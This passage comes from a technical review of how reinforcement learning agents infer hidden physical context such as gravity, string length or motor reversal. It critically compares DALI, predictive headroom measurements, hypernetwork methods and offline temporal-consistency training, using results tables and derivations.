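Röder and colleagues also prove a theorem about how much ĉₜ can reveal. Its main assumptions are:

- **Fixed context.** The environment draws c independently for each episode and then keeps it constant.
- **Lipschitz dynamics.** A small change in context changes the probabilities of the next state by at most a proportional amount: ‖P_c − P_c′‖₁ ≤ L‖c − c′‖.
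- **Noisy states.** Each observation is the true state plus Gaussian noise.
- **Mixing.** Events K steps apart are nearly independent. The remaining dependence is at most Ce^(−λK), where λ is the mixing rate.
- **An exploratory policy.** For any two contexts, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the K-step histories they produce is at least αK, for some α above zero. Longer histories therefore make the contexts easier to tell apart.
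- **A flexible encoder.** The encoder can approximate any continuous function.

The proof also requires that no single step favours one context over another by more than a fixed amount.

Let H(c) be the uncertainty about the context before the episode, and I(c; ĉₜ) the amount by which ĉₜ reduces it. The theorem states that the encoder can achieve

I(c; ĉₜ) ≥ (1 − δ)H(c)

with windows whose length is of the order of log(1/δ)/λ, after training on about 1/δ² of them. An estimator that used whole episodes of T steps would need about the same number of episodes, so short windows reduce the amount of data by a factor of about T/K. For a mixing rate of 0.1, which Röder and colleagues call typical, they give an example with windows of 64 steps. With episodes of 1,000 steps, the saving would be about sixteenfold.

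A further result compares the memory of DALI's deep version with DreamerV3's:

I(c; hₜ in DALI) ≥ I(c; hₜ in DreamerV3) − ε

where ε shrinks in proportion to e^(−λK/2). Read strictly, this guarantees only that DALI's memory holds almost as much information about the context as DreamerV3's, or more. To argue that DreamerV3 must lose information, the proof compares H(c) with the capacity of its memory. That argument works only if H(c) is larger. In these tasks the context is one or two numbers, while the memory has 512.

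The theorem assumes that the agent observes the true state plus noise. A camera image does not fit this description, so the theorem does not cover image-trained agents. The proof also assumes that if f predicts well, some function can recover the true context from ĉₜ. This fails when different contexts produce the same motion. No fixed α can hold for every pair of contexts in a continuous range, because two almost equal gravities produce almost equal motion, so the proof in effect replaces the range with a finite grid.

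Röder and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not address the policy's performance. An agent could hold accurate information about gravity and still choose bad actions. The theorem also assumes contexts from the training distribution, so it does not guarantee anything about extrapolation, where DALI made its largest gains.

### Gains within each kind of input

The table gives DALI's score relative to other agents that received the same kind of input. The Ball-in-Cup rows use the version with the cross-modal loss, and the Walker row uses the version without it.

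| Test | Compared with | Features | Pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-in-Cup, extrapolation | Hidden context (domain randomisation) | +87.9% | +96.4% |
| Ball-in-Cup, extrapolation | True context appended | +63.9% | +45.9% |
| Ball-in-Cup, extrapolation | True context throughout | +33.8% | +12.8% |
| Ball-in-Cup, mixed | True context throughout | +1.9% | −3.5% |
| Walker, extrapolation | True context appended | +11.3% | −2.4% |

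The Ball-in-Cup percentages are large partly because the scores they start from are so low. Even DALI's extrapolation scores there were below 0.4 with either input. Individual runs also varied a lot. Röder and colleagues estimate that, for both inputs, a randomly chosen DALI run has a probability above 0.6 of beating a randomly chosen run with hidden context. They call this moderate, and it means the DALI run did worse in up to four in ten such comparisons.

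In Walker, DALI's gain over domain randomisation was only 4.0% when learning from state features. The cross-modal loss helped in Ball-in-Cup but lowered most scores in Walker. Röder and colleagues suggest that Walker needs this loss less because actuator strength simply scales the torque, whereas the ball's motion is nonlinear. Choosing the better version of DALI for each task after seeing the scores slightly overstates its performance.

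In Ball-in-Cup, DALI raised the image-trained agent's score by 0.134 (96.4%) and the feature-trained agent's by 0.174, so the gap between them widened from 0.059 to 0.099. The image-trained agent caught up a little in relative terms, but its score would still need to rise another 36% to match the feature-trained agent's.

The method still mattered more than the type of input. With DALI, the image-trained agent scored 0.273, higher than both the feature-trained agent with no context encoder (0.198) and the feature-trained agent with the true context appended (0.227).

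### What the inferred context encodes

Röder and colleagues tested what the eight numbers represent by changing them one at a time:

1. They took an observation from a test episode and inferred ĉₜ from the preceding 50 steps.
2. The frozen world model imagined the next 50 steps.
3. They shifted one of the eight numbers by one standard deviation and imagined the 50 steps again from the same observation.
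4. After 2,500 such pairs, they trained classifiers to tell the shifted rollouts from the originals.

They repeated this for all eight numbers and ranked them by how well the classifiers did. A high rank means that shifting the number changes the model's predictions in a consistent way. Any number the model relies on could have that effect, so a high rank doesn't show that the number stands for a physical quantity.

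Röder and colleagues therefore shifted the top-ranked number to see what changed. In Ball-in-Cup this was the sixth number for both kinds of input. They set all the actions to zero, so that the ball swung freely. After the shift, the imagined ball stayed higher, as if the string were shorter, and swung faster. They conclude that the number encodes gravity and string length together.

A shorter string makes a pendulum swing back and forth more quickly even when gravity is unchanged, so the quicker swing alone is not evidence of stronger gravity. The ball's peak speed is better evidence. It rose in the feature-based rollouts, whereas a shorter string would have lowered it if gravity and the release angle had stayed the same.

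In Walker, the third number ranked highest. This time, Röder and colleagues kept the policy's actions. The robot fell and stayed down in the original rollout, but after the shift it got up and walked. They interpret the number as actuator strength, though weaker gravity would also make it easier for a fallen robot to stand. These comparisons are examples, and a more direct test of the interpretation would measure how accurately a probe can predict the true gravity and actuator strength from ĉₜ, inside and outside the training range.

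### Why an inferred context can beat the true one

Röder and colleagues think that agents given the true context overfit to the values they trained on. In extrapolation tests, these agents receive a context value outside their training range, and their networks may respond badly. Similarly, Mesbah and Wu found that their models generalised less well when they added global coordinates to local distances.

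The physics of Ball-in-Cup suggests how an inferred context could avoid this problem. For small swings, a pendulum's frequency depends only on the ratio of gravity to string length:

ω = √(g/l)

A gravity of 19.6 with a string of 0.6 gives almost the same ratio of gravity to string length as the defaults of 9.81 and 0.3. An agent given the true context receives two unfamiliar numbers, but an encoder that responds to the timing of the swing would receive a familiar signal. The sixth number in DALI's inferred context may encode something like this ratio, since the shift seemed to shorten the string and strengthen gravity together, and both changes raise the ratio. This explanation is untested, and it applies only when gravity and string length change in the same direction.

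Ndir, Biedenkapp and Awad (2024) offer another explanation in *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that an agent needs only the part of the context that affects its behaviour, and that the encoder should therefore learn together with the policy. They compared such an encoder with one that first learned to predict the next state and then stayed frozen. They ran each method 10 times, using only model-free agents with state features. The table gives normalised extrapolation scores.

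| Task and what varied | Encoder trained with the policy | Encoder trained to predict |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole, time between steps | 1.085 | 1.005 |
| Pendulum, length | −0.034 | −0.479 |
| MountainCar, engine power | −0.123 | 0.553 |
| Ant, torso mass | 1.064 | 0.946 |

Training the encoder jointly with the policy worked better in three of the four tasks, although neither agent beat a random policy on Pendulum. DALI's encoder learns by prediction, so joint training does not explain why DALI outperformed an agent given the true context.

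On Ant, a four-legged robot, the agent given the true mass did substantially worse than both agents that inferred the context. It also did much worse in training, where even an agent with no information about the mass outperformed it. The extra input must have made learning harder, because overfitting to the training range can't explain a failure inside that range. One possible reason is that the training masses ran from 25 to 75, which would have been much larger than most of the agent's other inputs if it received them unscaled.

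The inferred context on Ant seems to have contained very little information about the mass. Ndir and colleagues trained a random forest, a standard prediction method, to recover the mass from each encoder's output. The mean squared error was 1,108 for the encoder trained with the policy and 1,222 for the other. Always guessing the average of the test masses would have given a lower error, about 990. The inferred context worked better than the true one on this task, but probably not because it estimated the mass well.

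The true context is hard to replace with an inferred one in MountainCar, where the agent has to drive a car up a steep slope. In some contexts the engine power is negative, so the same action pushes the car the opposite way. In training, the agent that was given the true value of the engine power did far better than either agent that had to infer it.

DALI's encoder may also help for reasons that have little to do with context. The agents given the true context had no second network reading the recent history, so they lacked any other information ĉₜ carries, such as velocity. Smirnov, Ennadir and colleagues (2026) note in *When Does Dynamics Randomization Test Context Inference?* that a context encoder can improve learning even when it has little missing information to add. A fairer comparison would give DALI's encoder to an agent that also receives the true context.

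### Why the true context wins in some image tests

DALI's advantage over agents given the true context was smaller from pixels than from features in all four comparisons in the table of gains, and in two of them DALI did slightly worse than those agents from pixels. Röder and colleagues think the true context helps an agent extract the right visual features.

The true gravity value is also equally exact whichever input the agent receives, while a value inferred from images is less accurate because motion is hard to measure in them. As with the delivery robot, an image-trained agent may also benefit more from knowing one hidden quantity exactly because it has more of them to estimate.

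In the mixed tests, one of the two context values stays inside its training range, so an agent given the true context receives less unfamiliar input. That may be why DALI's lead over the contextual RSSM in Ball-in-Cup fell from 33.8% in extrapolation to 1.9% in the mixed tests, even with state features.

Röder and colleagues did not test DALI on CartPole. Inferring the context seems unlikely to solve the pole-length problem, because the encoder would have to work from the same unfamiliar images that the rest of the agent already handles poorly. A perfect estimate of the length might not be enough either, since image-trained agents did badly on unfamiliar poles even when they received the exact length.

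## When does inferring the context have anything to add?

Inferring a hidden context can improve an agent's predictions only if the agent's current input doesn't already reveal the context's effects. It can improve the agent's score only if knowing the context would change the best action. Three studies from 2026 are relevant to these conditions, but none used images, so applying their results to image-trained agents is an extrapolation.

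### Predictive headroom

Smirnov and colleagues use the term *predictive headroom* for the information that the context adds about the next state once the current state and action are known. For context θ, state s, action a and next state s′, it is a conditional mutual information:

I(θ; s′ | s, a) = E[KL(T_θ(· | s, a) ‖ T̄(· | s, a))]

T_θ is the transition function under context θ. T̄ is the average of these functions, with each context weighted by how likely it is given s and a. The expectation is over the contexts, states and actions in the collected data. If the headroom is zero, giving the context to even a perfect predictor would not improve its predictions.

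Suppose a hidden wind blows either east or west for a whole episode and moves the agent one square after every action. On a square that the agent reaches equally often under both winds, knowing the wind adds ln 2, or 0.693 nats, of information (nats are the unit for natural logarithms). If 95% of the visits to a square happen under the east wind, the agent's position already gives most of the information about the wind, so knowing the wind adds only 0.199 nats.

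Smirnov and colleagues measured this in a walled grid with 6×6 open squares. The wind had a random direction and strength along each axis, and walls blocked it. They recorded 5,000 episodes of random actions and calculated the value of knowing the wind in three ways:

- 0.871 nats, counting every open square equally and giving every wind its original probability
- 0.620, counting squares by how often the agent visited them
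- 0.077, also weighting each wind by how often it accompanied the agent's visits to that square.

The first drop occurs because the agent often stood where the wind made less difference, for example against a wall. The second is much larger and comes mainly from the agent's position, since an agent on the east side has probably had an east wind. Episode length may also contribute, because episodes ended when the agent reached a goal in one corner, so winds that blew it there produced less data.

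Headroom can also be low because the contexts barely differ. In another version of the grid, actions failed with a hidden probability of up to 0.9. The three values were 0.062, 0.059 and 0.055, so the agent's position revealed very little about the context, but there was little to learn anyway.

### Evidence stored in velocity

In a third task, one of four hidden corners attracts a point mass, and the state consists of the mass's position and velocity. If all four corners are equally likely, knowing the right one improves prediction of the next step by 1.006 nats. At the states the mass actually visited, the possible improvement was only 0.109 nats.

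With the study's constants, the mass's velocity usually points towards the correct corner after ten steps. Near the centre, the attraction changes the velocity by 0.0225 per step along each axis, about the same as the random noise in one step. Over ten steps, the attraction adds 0.225, while the noise and the random actions partly cancel and typically add about 0.12. The position is much less informative at this stage, because the attraction has moved the mass by only about 0.06 from a random starting point.

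Smirnov and colleagues then reset parts of the state during the episode without changing the context. A full reset in the wind task gave the agent a random position and direction. In the attractor task, it gave the mass a random position and set its velocity to zero.

| Reset | Headroom, wind | Headroom, attractor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.078 | 0.112 |
| Position only, every 10 steps | – | 0.143 (+28%) |
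| Full, every 10 steps | 0.411 | 0.473 (+324%) |
| Full, every 2 steps | 0.723 | – |

Resetting the position alone made little difference because the velocity still held most of the evidence. The resets also changed which states the agent visited, so the increases don't come entirely from erased evidence. In the wind task, for example, frequent resets kept moving the agent away from the walls.

A single image doesn't show velocity, so it should also hide much of this evidence. It is therefore reasonable to infer that an agent that sees single images has more to gain from context inference than one with state features, though Smirnov and colleagues did not test this. The inference doesn't apply to a context that the image shows, such as pole length. It is also limited because hiding the velocity isn't the same as setting it to zero. An unknown velocity makes the next image harder to predict,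 which can mask a small effect of the context. Several frames or a recurrent memory would restore part of the evidence, although velocity estimates from images are often poor.

An agent with more to gain from inferring the context does not necessarily gain more. In Ball-in-Cup, DALI improved the image-trained agent's extrapolation score by a larger percentage than the feature-trained agent's, but by fewer points.

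Headroom measures how much knowing the context improves prediction, not how much it improves reward. In CartPole, knowing gravity helps predict how a leaning pole will move, but agents without that information balanced the pole almost perfectly. All the headroom measurements also come from random actions, and a trained policy would visit different states, where the headroom may differ.

### Contexts that one policy can serve

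Benad, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts*, classify sets of contexts by whether a single policy can do well in all of them. The policy may use only the current state, without memory or information about the context. Let J̄_c(π) be its return in context c, rescaled using fixed bounds for the task, and let π*_c be the best policy for that context. The contexts are *non-overlapping* if there is some ε > 0 such that, for every such policy π,

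max_c [J̄_c(π*_c) − J̄_c(π)] ≥ ε

Every policy then loses at least ε in at least one context. If no such ε exists, the contexts are *overlapping*.

Taken literally, this definition would make many ordinary changes in physics non-overlapping, because ε can be tiny. Benad and colleagues call the definition conceptual, and in practice they base the labels on how well agents without context perform and whether the contexts require incompatible actions. Gravity, mass and friction usually count as overlapping.

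A clear non-overlapping case is actuator inversion, in which a hidden switch reverses the motors, so that in CartPole a push to the left moves the cart to the right. Running a policy with reversed motors is equivalent to running its mirror image with normal motors. If the maximum score is 1, and the scores of a policy and its mirror image with normal motors never add up to more than 1, then no memoryless policy can average more than 0.5 across the two settings, however long it trains.

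The Actuator Inversion Benchmark contains tasks of both kinds. Some reverse the motors of CartPole, a running robot or a jointed arm, and others swap two controls. The overlapping tasks include Ball-in-Cup with varying gravity and string length, and Walker with varying gravity and actuator strength. Agents train on 20 contexts per task. The extrapolation tests use physical quantities outside the training range, but both motor directions occur in training. For example, a CartPole test may combine an unfamiliar pole length with reversed motors, which the agent has already encountered.

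### Appending the context or generating weights from it

The usual way to give a policy the context is to append it to the state. If the network uses the common ReLU activation, its output is then a piecewise linear function of the state and context together. Reversing an action means multiplying the desired push s by the context c, which is 1 or −1. If c can take any value in a range, a piecewise linear function can only approximate c × s, using many small pieces. A *hypernetwork*, which generates the weights of another network, can represent the product exactly. It turns the context into a weight W(c), and the other network multiplies its input by that weight.

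Benad and colleagues' proof of this advantage assumes a continuous range of contexts. With a true switch that is always 1 or −1, and s between −1 and 1, an ordinary network can also compute the product exactly:

c × s = ½(|s + c| − |s − c|)

The formula fails for values in between. With c = 0.5 and s = 0.5, it gives 0.5 instead of 0.25. Benad and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that knows the switch's setting can choose between two behaviours. They expect the main difficulty to arise when the agent has to infer the context from noisy experience, because its estimate can then fall between the two settings.

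Their method, DMA*-SH, works as follows:

1. A context encoder samples a fifth of the recent steps, from a window of 24 or 128 depending on the task. Each step consists of the state, the action and the resulting change in state. During training, the method blanks out 40% of these vectors at random.
2. A recurrent network compresses the sample into eight numbers, normalised as two groups of four that each sum to one.
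3. A hypernetwork turns the eight numbers into the weights of a small network called an adapter.
4. The same adapter weights go into the dynamics model, the policy and the critic. In each, the adapter changes the internal features x to x + W₂ ReLU(W₁x).
5. The error in predicting the next change in state trains the encoder and the hypernetwork. Reward does not.

Step 5 was essential. Without it, the policy's training signal also changed the hypernetwork, and returns fell almost to zero in the non-overlapping tasks tested.

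### What the benchmark found

The table gives interquartile means of the normalised scores in extrapolation, with 10 training runs per agent. All the agents except the recurrent one use soft actor-critic.

| Agent | Overlapping contexts | Non-overlapping contexts |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation, no memory | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Recurrent agent (Amago-2) | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Inferred context appended | 0.55 | 0.61 |
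| Inferred context appended, with masking and normalisation | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| True context appended | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| True context through hypernetworks | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| DMA*-SH | 0.59 | 0.73 |

Across all the tasks, DMA*-SH scored 58.1% higher than domain randomisation and 11.5% higher than the agent with the true context appended. Its lead over domain randomisation was 97.3% in non-overlapping tasks but only 7.3% in overlapping ones. Domain randomisation without memory did not learn the non-overlapping tasks well, and DMA*-SH already led by 90.9% in their training contexts, so most of its lead in those tasks has little to do with extrapolation.

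The recurrent agent, which has no separate context encoder, scored 0.63 in non-overlapping tasks, almost as much as the agent with the true context appended, although it had many more parameters than the others. More than half of DMA*-SH's improvement over a plain context encoder came from masking and normalisation, which raised the score from 0.61 to 0.68. The shared hypernetwork then raised it to 0.73.

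In Ball-in-Cup, the agent with the true context appended scored 821 out of 1,000 in extrapolation, compared with 719 for DMA*-SH. Röder and colleagues found that DALI did better than agents that received the true context. Inferring the context therefore has no consistent advantage even on the same task, though the two studies used different algorithms and context ranges.

Benad and colleagues tested their agents on state features, not pixels, and the encoder works on changes in the state vector. Still, reversed motors may be one of the easier contexts to infer from images. In CartPole, reversing a push changes the pole's angular velocity nearly 20 times as much as removing gravity would at a lean of 0.1 radians. A rough velocity estimate could therefore be enough to detect a reversal within a few pushes.

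### Temporal consistency in offline training

*Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning* tests context inference in agents that learn from fixed recordings of related tasks and then face a new one. The tasks can differ in their rewards as well as their physics. A context encoder turns recorded transitions, including their rewards, into a task vector z. A world model then uses z to predict several steps ahead, and training minimises

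Σₕ γʰ [‖D(x̂ₜ₊ₕ, aₜ₊ₕ, z) − xₜ₊ₕ₊₁‖² + (R(x̂ₜ₊ₕ, aₜ₊ₕ, z) − rₜ₊ₕ)²]

The sum covers five steps. D predicts the next latent state, R predicts the reward r, and x̂ is the model's prediction from the step before. The target x comes from encoding the real observation. *Temporal consistency* means the predicted latent states agree with the encoded ones over all five steps.

A lasting context should be more useful for predicting further ahead. In the CartPole example used for DALI, gravity moved the pole at most 6% as far as its existing rotation did in one step. Over five steps, the figure rises to about 18%. This is a simple small-angle calculation, not a result from the study.

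The full method adds a contrastive objective, which pulls together task vectors from the same task and separates those from different tasks. On tasks outside the training distribution, with no practice episodes, the method had the highest average return in eight of nine simulated robot environments, with six runs per method. Some of the leads were very small, and some of the target speeds counted as outside the distribution lay between the training speeds. In the two environments where only the physics changed, the method scored 583 against the next best 551 with an unfamiliar body mass, but 474 against the best competitor's 485 with unfamiliar friction.

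Temporal consistency was not enough on its own. When the robot's target direction varied, an encoder trained only for temporal consistency gave a return of 488 on tasks from the training distribution, compared with 858 for the contrastive objective alone and 863 for both. These agents also had three practice episodes. Adding temporal consistency to the contrastive objective made little difference on these tasks but helped in some environments outside the training distribution.

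They also compared the full method with DreamerV3, with three runs of each. All the test tasks came from the training distribution, and the agents had no practice episodes.

| Robot | What varied | DreamerV3 | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | target direction | −4 | 650 |
| Cheetah | target speed | 179 | 664 |
| Finger | target speed | 187 | 947 |
| Walker | target speed | 150 | 706 |
| Walker | torso length and target speed | 644 | 940 |
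| Walker | friction | 524 | 581 |
| Hopper | mass | 555 | 580 |

DreamerV3 did better when the tasks required similar behaviour, and it came close to the full method only when mass or friction changed. The researchers also suspect that the policy exploited errors in a world model that no new experience could correct.

Another likely reason is that the standard DreamerV3 memory receives observations and actions but not rewards. If only the target direction or speed changes, the physics is the same in every task, so nothing in that memory shows which target is active. Predictive headroom covers only the next state, so it would be zero in these tasks even though knowing the context is essential. DreamerV3's failure here is therefore weak evidence about whether it can infer hidden physics.

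This study also used only state features, and its context encoder would probably need changes to work with images. The encoder processes each transition separately and averages the results, which usually worked as well as a transformer, and much better than a GRU in several environments. With state features, one transition includes the velocity before and after an action, so it can reveal the robot's mass. Two successive images show roughly how fast the robot is moving but not how the action changed its speed. An image-based encoder would need at least three frames at a time, or a memory that already contains the velocity.
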